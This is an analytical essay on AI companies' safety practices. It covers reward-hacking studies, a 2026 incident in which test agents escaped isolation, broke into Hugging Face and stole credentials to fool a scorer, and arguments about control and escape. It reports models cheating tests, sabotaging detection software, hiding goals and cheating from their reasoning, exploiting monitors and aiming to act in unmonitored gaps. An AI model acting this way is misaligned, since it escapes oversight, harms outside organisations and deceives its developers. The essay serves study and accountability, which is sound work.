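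The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. Suppose that a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and that the grader marked it down only then. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would involve

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in every million attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) A difference this small would not show up in the average reward or the monitoring score. But frontier training is so large that even this fraction might be enough to teach the model to keep quiet about such wishes. The company would then have lost the evidence it most wanted. Redwood Research thought this unlikely and put the chance that the model had learned to suppress thoughts of this sort at perhaps 3%. Even then, it expected the reasoning to give the model away if it tried to do something harmful.

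Outsiders could not settle the question, partly because companies treat the amount of reinforcement learning they use as a commercial secret. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The analysis would seem reasonable to readers who trust OpenAI to report its evidence fairly but, as the reviewer notes, would not convince those who suspect the company of choosing favourable results.

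A few months earlier, in its critique of Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding this mistake. It did so because OpenAI's models often described their intention to misbehave in their reasoning, and because it had heard that people at the company were working hard to protect the chain of thought. Both may well have been true, but neither showed that the training process was free of the error. A small amount of accidental grading could leave a model's reasoning as frank as before, and hard-working staff can miss things. OpenAI itself seems not to have known about the error until it ran the scan.

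This makes it risky to rank companies by the mistakes they have admitted. A company that searches its old training runs and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. How each company found its errors is more informative. OpenAI built a detector that might prevent a repeat, whereas Anthropic found and fixed one error but still had a larger one of the same kind. Even this comparison is shaky, since both companies trained several models before noticing their errors, and outsiders know only what the two chose to publish.

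### Learning to cheat and then to do worse

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks would also misbehave elsewhere (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). This would be a more alarming effect than hidden reasoning, which is subtle.

The researchers first made sure that the model knew how to pass tests without solving the problem. It could, for example, stop the program before the tests ran, or create an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described several of these tricks. In another, they put hints in the instructions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming environments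 from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Finally, they tested it in situations unrelated to passing tests.

At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour on the other tests became worse. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding those goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

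The researchers had deliberately taught the model the tricks and kept the loopholes open, so these figures do not describe a normal product. Anthropic says that small changes to its usual training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. It adds that the models in the study were much weaker than Mythos Preview, which limits what it can infer about that model from the results.

The experiment also provides no evidence about how human organisations work, because it had only one team, which chose the faulty environments on purpose. It measured what happens once such faults reach a model, not how often a hurried company lets them through or whether a better culture would catch more of them. Anthropic found faults in more than a tenth of its environments during its month-long freeze, which is better evidence on those two questions, though it is only one case.

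An honest engineer who overlooked a loophole would produce the same cheating model as a cynical one who left it in, so the result also doesn't mean that models absorb their developers' characters. Whether the model learns to cheat depends on whether somebody closed the loophole. A company's values make a difference only if they lead its staff to spend time looking for loopholes.

### Repeating the experiment in other models

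In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download: two sizes of Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI. With hints in the instructions, all four models learned to cheat in most of the training runs, even though the instructions told them not to. With documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved. The researchers trained each model twice, changing only the random starting conditions.

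| Model | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The wider misbehaviour was real but inconsistent. A model that framed a colleague in most cases might score close to zero on other tests, and two runs of the same training gave quite different results. Some of the misbehaviour may have had other causes. The smaller Olmo model became slightly worse even when the researchers trained it with the loopholes closed. The larger one had already become worse after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's researchers had not seen in their own model.

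Golechha and colleagues made a configuration error of their own, which gave some models both the documents and the hints. This unplanned combination produced their most extreme examples of misbehaviour.

Another of their findings suggests that an ordinary technical choice can teach a model to conceal its reasons, even when no grader scores the content of its reasoning. Developers often add a penalty that stops a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, one model learned to cheat while stating in its reasoning that it was solving the problem properly. Without the penalty, the model was open about the cheating in its reasoning. In a follow-up, Golechha and colleagues describe this as a difference between two training runs, which is too few to show that the penalty was responsible.

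Anthropic has since run a much larger experiment, training a more capable model, of the same class as its Opus products, on 80 real environments that it knew allowed cheating. The aim was to get a rough picture of what might happen if the company put less effort into preventing cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model escaped from its restricted computer, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. This makes it plausible that rewarded cheating contributed to real incidents, including the one in 2026 that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

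The model behaved well when there was no grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was inclined to preserve itself or sabotage research. This is reassuring, but it also made the problem hard to find, because ordinary alignment tests showed little wrong. Anthropic had the same difficulty outside the laboratory. In assessing that year's cybersecurity incidents, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. A company that lets loopholes into training therefore cannot count on its final tests to detect the resulting misalignment.

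### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost all the time, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because cheating with permission does not break a rule, so it is less likely to teach the model to break rules in general. Similarly, a security tester who breaks into a building at the owner's request does not learn to be a burglar. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic used it as a backup when it trained Mythos Preview.

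Inoculation does less to stop the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of several remedies, found that inoculation gave modest protection against learning to cheat but somewhat reduced performance, and its effects varied widely between runs. Penalising attempts that a monitor had flagged worked better than leaving them out of training. But inaccurate monitors made the penalised models worse at programming, and in some cases the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

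If a sentence in the instructions can prevent most of the wider damage, building environments carefully may matter less than the experiments first suggest. A disorganised company could add the sentence as easily as a careful one. But its model would still cheat on customers' programming tasks, and the added sentence can interfere with other safeguards. When Anthropic tested its training monitor, the monitor missed one reward hack because an inoculation prompt had described the hack as permitted.

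## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 as an organisational case

Faults in training matter more once a model can act on what it has learned. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. Agents using these models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, so the incident is also evidence about how a frontier AI company handles warnings.

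### What OpenAI's staff knew

Almost everything the public knows about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August, the company published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The first warning came in late May. OpenAI was training new research models and had meant many of the agents to work alone, without internet access. An internal team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. This team was in the best position to raise the alarm, but OpenAI does not say whom the team told or whether it had the power to stop the training. The training continued, and the model that later led the attack was trained while both loopholes were open.

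On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. The staff advised that stopping the test was not necessary. OpenAI does not explain this advice or say who was responsible for the final decision. The staff seem not to have known that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.

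The agents kept that control for more than a week, until their activity overloaded the service late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI treated the problem as a security incident, and its leaders could presumably have kept the tests switched off until someone had explained the agents' behaviour. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, and the team in May had seen the same kind of activity. Neither observation seems to have reached the people who needed it, and tests resumed on 7 July.

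Within about a day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and one another. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July the security tool raised another alarm, and responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. A delay of a few hours would hardly matter in ordinary training, but these agents were acting faster than the responders. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and connected the agents to the Hugging Face incident.

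### Rewarded cheating and missing safeguards

OpenAI reviewed the training afterwards and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. When tools were missing or broken, agents increasingly explored the systems around them for another way to finish the task. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a positive reward. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed, and these findings do not show how the model would have behaved without them.

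The test made cheating more tempting. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer would check their work, so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

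OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, with good reason, because a test with them on would partly measure the safeguards. But safety then depended on the isolation of the test environment, and on somebody noticing if the isolation failed. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, and it used them on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring it had at the time might have done less well, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve it. Even so, OpenAI had a useful tool and did not use it where its other safeguards were weakest, which was more an organisational failure than a technical one.

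### The changes OpenAI made

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It calls staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to safety and security work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

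The 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue a test. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had a strong enough reason to stop it. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch likewise had to prove that it was unsafe.

The rule could still fail if staff get used to dismissing alarms as false. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

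### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate and limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it did not cover the warning in late May. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. None of the questions covered who at OpenAI had known about the warnings or decided to continue.

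The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

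The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions.

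The inquiry is still good evidence about the agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts to check that they had most of the relevant activity. The inquiry provides almost no independent evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that it did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley nevertheless cited the inquiry when he accused OpenAI of knowing about that behaviour and letting the tests go on. The support for his accusation comes from OpenAI's own account of May and June.

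Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked was no substitute for publishing the facts, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would give outside evaluators more access.

### Technology, communication or management

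OpenAI's technical report presents the incident mainly as a technical failure. The agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software to escape from an environment that OpenAI had tested. On this reading, the remedies are stronger isolation and better training, and both would probably help. But OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it found in early July, and the agents needed only about a day to find others. Someone who knew that agents had been trying to reach the internet and one another since May would have had more reason to expect this than someone who saw only a compromised service.

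That points to a failure of communication and authority, which OpenAI partly accepts. In its post, the company blames weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on, and concedes that some of the warnings "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" instead. Better communication might not have been enough, though, because the on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June and still saw no need to stop. They may have grown used to agents behaving oddly, a case of the normalisation of deviance, but OpenAI has not published enough to tell. They may also have lacked a rule, agreed in advance, that unapproved cooperation between agents was a reason to stop.

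Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think both explanations place too little blame on managers. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits. They consider the incident a conventional failure of safeguards, for which regulators and courts can hold a company accountable. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved may help the company build its defence. They count 64 days of operational failures, from the first warning in May to the discovery on 29 July that a last copy of the research model was still running.

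People at OpenAI made some of the important decisions. They ran the tests without the monitors, and restarted them two days after finding that agents had taken over a service. But the chronology that Nguyen and colleagues give makes the decision of 27 June look worse than it was. It attaches the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to that date, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted them between 8 and 13 July, so the on-call staff could not have known about them. The 64 days also include ten days after OpenAI had begun to stop the tests. The agents' behaviour matters too, because nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, and a manager who wants to prevent another attack needs to know why they did.

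The three explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Better reporting would not have helped if managers had all the facts and restarted the tests to save time, while replacing those managers might achieve little if they lacked the facts. To find out which explanations apply, investigators would need to know who approved the restart, what that person had heard about the earlier warnings, and whether there was a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and some of them can demand internal documents that METR had no right to see.

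A later dispute raises doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff can pass on warnings. In October the company fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a statement published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. The dismissals cannot explain decisions that other people made months earlier, but they could affect whether staff report the next warning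 sign.

### The flattering chatbot of 2025

OpenAI had discounted a much vaguer warning the year before. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

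OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days after the launch was complete. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over doubts like the testers', even when the metrics looked good.

In both cases, people noticed something odd but the work continued. In 2025 the decision-makers heard the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the favourable numbers, whereas in 2026 the leaders handling the July incident apparently never received the warnings. OpenAI's 2025 promise would not have helped, because it covered launches, and the main model in the 2026 incident was internal and not intended for release.

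The flattering model could do harm only through what it told people, and OpenAI restored the old version in about a day. The agents of 2026 broke into other organisations' computers themselves. By most measures the flattering model did less harm, but this is not certain, because there is no count of how many people acted on its encouragement. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

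The comparison fits the claim that organisations matter more as AI systems grow more capable, since a similar weakness seems to have done more damage once the models were more capable. But two cases from one company cannot prove it. They differ in more than capability, because one was a public release and the other an internal test with reduced safeguards. Both also attracted attention because they went wrong. A proper test would compare well-run and badly run companies with similar models, then repeat the comparison with more capable models to see whether the gap in damage had grown.

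### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The models did not need to escape the test environment because they already had internet access, although their instructions said they did not. This resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps to run such tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the intrusions.

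In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). If the same error caused both companies' incidents, it was a common-mode failure across companies. A company that improves its own habits can still depend on a supplier that its competitors also use.

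These disclosures make it harder to blame the Hugging Face incident on something peculiar to OpenAI. Anthropic admits that its efforts to improve monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. OpenAI had much the same gap. Staff at both companies may have worried less about tests because they thought of the targets as imaginary. But the incidents were not equally serious, and Anthropic describes its own as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

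Published incidents are also a poor sample of all incidents. Google knew in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests, but Willison (2026) notes that the company said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it had stayed silent because the models had done no harm and had stopped once they identified the targets as real.

### Hindsight and the alarms that came to nothing

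People who know the outcome will find the warnings from May and June clearer than the staff did at the time. OpenAI has not said how many other alarms its staff received in those weeks, or how many came to nothing. Without these numbers, it is hard to tell whether the decision of 27 June was careless or the same decision that had turned out well many times before.

A decision that usually turns out well can still be a bad one. Pausing a test is worthwhile if

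*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that a pause would prevent a serious incident, *H* is the harm from such an incident and *C* is the cost of pausing. Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 500 similar alarms and that a pause would prevent an incident after only one of them. Staff who always carried on would be right 99.8% of the time. But pausing every time would still be the better policy if an incident cost more than 500 times as much as a pause. A few hours' delay to a test is cheap, whereas OpenAI had to shut down a family of research models and postpone its largest training run, so the condition might well hold. With 50,000 alarms for every incident, it might not, and the staff would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

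We also don't know how many companies ignored similar warnings and had no incident. Perrow raised this objection to accident investigations. Anthropic's total of 141,006 runs is a rare published figure, but it counts tests rather than warnings. OpenAI's new rules could provide better evidence. Its staff must now judge quickly whether each serious alarm is false, so the company could publish how many alarms it receives, how often it pauses work and how many alarms turn out to be real.

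## Arguments that organisation matters more as capability rises

Supporters of the scaling claim rely less on incidents like OpenAI's than on an argument about how AI development changes as the systems improve. The argument has five premises. As AI systems become more capable, each lapse can do more harm, and companies have less chance to learn from a failure and recover. AI does more of the development work, so people have less attention to give each part of it. A more capable system is more likely to find a single gap its developers left. Safety tests also become harder to trust, so more depends on judgement.

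Someone could accept some of these arguments and reject others. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, relies mostly on the arguments about growing harm and the difficulty of recovery. Redwood Research worries more about AI doing the work, and about the gaps and bad measurements that people then overlook.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

In October 2026 The Atlantic published Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objects to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's term for releasing a system,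 finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards.

Robinson argues that finding faults by letting them happen "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). The failures grow with the technology's capabilities, and at some point they become too large for a company to learn from afterwards. The company then needs, he says, "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

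In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that trial and error had worked well for chatbots. He thought that agents, which act in the world, needed far more rigour and redundancy than OpenAI's models had needed even a few months earlier. His example was an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Airlines have enough fail-safes to stop this from causing a crash, but AI companies do not yet have equivalent ones.

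He blames the shortage of fail-safes on culture. People who have succeeded through extreme confidence tend to start with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, he writes in a passage in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says that before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

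Robinson thinks good organisation becomes more necessary as capability rises, but he does not claim that it is sufficient. If he thought running OpenAI like a nuclear plant would be enough, he would not need to ask for new science.

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he is well placed to describe how it works. His account is weaker evidence of change over time, because the published extracts do not compare how often staff made mistakes in 2023 and in 2026, and because employees who were satisfied with the company's care had no reason to resign and write about it. But the argument depends only partly on his testimony. Anyone can check the reasoning that trial and error produces failures, and the claim that those failures are getting larger rests on evidence from outside his essay.

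### More harm from each lapse

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If such a model lacked a safeguard, someone could use it to do things that no chatbot of 2023 could have helped with. According to Financial Express, Robinson imagines agents working around the clock to hold hospital computers for ransom, and he also worries about power and water supplies. His greatest fear is a system that pursues its own agenda and that people cannot shut down, though he thinks this is still some way off.

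This is Dietterich's point about the machine gun. However, the harm from an attack also depends on the defences, which AI can improve too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window" in which AI helps people find and repair weaknesses, detect intrusions and respond to attacks on a previously impossible scale. If hospitals and power companies improved their security as fast as models improved at hacking, a lapse at an AI company might do no more damage than before.

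OpenAI calls the advantage potentially temporary. It also lists decades-old problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, which will probably slow defenders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better defences elsewhere would also do little about a model that has learned to mislead the company that trains it.

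Another objection is that harm depends on access as well as capability. A strong model in a sealed environment may be able to do less harm than a weaker one with a company's passwords, so test scores alone are not enough to estimate the harm a model could do. This weakens the claim that organisation matters more as capability rises, but only partly, because somebody at the company decides what the model can access. The more a model could do with a given set of permissions, the more harm that person can cause by granting too many.

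### Learning from failure

The best argument against Robinson is that nobody knows how to get things right the first time, so companies have to learn from use. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, according to the passage Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. If that were true, a developer could only prepare by practising, and might treat a weak model with great caution for that reason. OpenAI did this when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. OpenAI concludes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

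OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. The company began to let outside developers use its models in June 2020, and about two years later it wrote that this had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most.

A more recent example concerns a much more capable system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use by its staff, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that covers the model's whole course of action. It then restored limited access. More planning might not have helped, because the planners would have needed to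 foresee failures that nobody had seen. (OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff connected their own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.)

The industries that Robinson admires learned in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* supports his advice but notes that aviation and nuclear power developed their methods through disasters that killed thousands of people. An AI company that adopted those methods would still have to learn for itself how its own technology fails.

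But a company can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it and the company survives and can repair most of the damage. The failure also has to resemble later ones closely enough for the company to learn something about them, and staff have to learn the lesson before they get the next model. The trial of the long-running model seems to have met these conditions. The Hugging Face attack met fewer of them, since OpenAI did not notice it for days, and repairs the company had made just before the attack held for only about a day.

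Rising capability could weaken all of these conditions. A stronger agent may be better at hiding what it has done, and faster development leaves less time between models. If people permanently lost control of a system, nobody could apply the lesson. Robinson argues that such a loss would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, yet AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear plants.

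Someone who expects gradual progress can reply that failures will also get worse gradually, so companies should see some moderately bad failures before any terrible one and have time to change. This is plausible, but it makes the response to warnings more important, because a company gains little from early failures if it carries on as before.

This is a reason to keep trials small, with few users, narrow permissions and a reliable way to stop, not to abandon them. OpenAI's trial of the long-running model was still trial and error, but it apparently exposed only OpenAI's own staff to the errors. Robinson and OpenAI may therefore disagree more about how much damage a single failure should be able to do than about whether to learn from failure.

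### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to Robinson's essay in a statement carried by The Indian Express. It said that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

OpenAI's experience suggests that organisation matters more as capability rises. In August it paused the training of its powerful models for two weeks, according to Profile's Russian report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Training and testing continued on a smaller scale. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI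 also estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

In the same week as Robinson's essay, the company shelved the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed its safety tests.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. It also relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm, which is close to the redundancy Robinson asked for.

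The August pause is weak evidence against Robinson, because it followed an attack on another company's systems and so fits his description of a company that fixes problems after they occur. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. Outsiders cannot tell from this how demanding the tests were, or whether OpenAI would do the same if a competitor were about to overtake it.

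Robinson and OpenAI disagree about whether the company is careful enough, but OpenAI accepts that more capable models require more of it. It says that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their rapidly growing capabilities, and it is willing to release models more slowly to achieve this.

### When AI does the development work

Redwood Research makes a different argument in its critique of Anthropic, based on technical errors that exposed models' private reasoning to the code that scored them. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand over more of their development to AI. Today's models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check. If an engineer asks such a model to build a hundred training environments, they may all pass the engineer's tests but contain a fault that nobody thought to test for. Later models might also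 introduce faults on purpose.

Redwood Research expects this to be worst during an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. It thinks such a period would by default be confusing and frantic, with a few people trying to oversee a great deal of work by AI systems they cannot fully trust.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows the difficulty. Its three investigators had six days. If they had worked ten hours a day and read everything themselves, they would have had about nine seconds for each of the agents' messages and files, and no time for the transcripts. They relied so heavily on AI that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

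The main objection to this premise is that AI can also increase the total amount of checking. An automated monitor can read all of a model's training transcripts, most of which people never read. OpenAI used an automated search to discover that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning, a problem its staff had missed in several models. Scrutiny could therefore improve overall even as human attention is spread more thinly.

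But the search succeeded because people at OpenAI already knew which error to look for, partly from Anthropic's disclosure of the same error. An AI checker may have the same weakness as the AI developer it checks, if both have learned mainly to satisfy tests. For now, people decide what the monitors look for and which alarms to take seriously. Those few decisions affect much more work than they used to, so a bad one does more harm. This premise is narrower than "people are too busy to check", and it would fail if AI systems became good at choosing what to check.

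### Redwood Research's forecast

The grading errors at Anthropic mostly caused embarrassment. They left outsiders with less reason to trust the written reasoning of models that were not very dangerous. Redwood Research predicts that such errors will soon have worse consequences, because companies plan to rely on safety measurements during an intelligence explosion, perhaps even to decide when to pause. An unnoticed error in those measurements could let a company continue with false confidence. Redwood Research therefore wants Anthropic to repair its processes while a failure damages only the company's reputation.

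The forecast has no date, and it will come true only if models become dangerous enough for a wrong decision to matter and companies base that decision on measurements that such errors can spoil. When the errors occurred, Anthropic was not relying much on its models' written reasoning to argue that the models were safe. A company with several independent kinds of evidence could lose one of them and still make the right decision.

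The errors also do not show that mistakes are becoming more common, because the larger one, which Anthropic reported later, had affected earlier models too. Redwood Research's argument is about the harm the same carelessness will do later, so it would hold even if Anthropic's staff made no more mistakes than before. The attack on Hugging Face was already worse than embarrassing, though far short of a catastrophe.

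### The one gap left open

Capability could also matter because an AI agent might search for people's mistakes and exploit them, which an aeroplane does not do when Robinson's mechanic ticks the wrong box. Redwood Research says that measures to control an untrustworthy model are only about as effective as their weakest point, because a capable model could learn which of its actions nobody monitors.

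Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of an agent's actions. The company will see nearly all of the agent's misbehaviour if it occurs at random, but none of it if the agent can identify the unmonitored 0.1% and misbehaves only there. An auditor who looked only at coverage would give both cases the same grade. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% helps against the second kind of agent only if it closes the gap the agent uses or makes gaps too hard to find.

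Ajeya Cotra, another of the Hugging Face investigators, told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from an isolated environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. Most attempts may fail, but a company that runs thousands of agents gives them many opportunities to escape.

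Cotra's warning assumes that future agents have the same motives as those that attacked Hugging Face. A well-aligned model would not try to escape, so better alignment could make the remaining gaps less important even as models become better at finding them. Robinson partly agrees. He says that if a model is better at escaping than people are at containing it, people will have to rely on it wanting to do the right thing.

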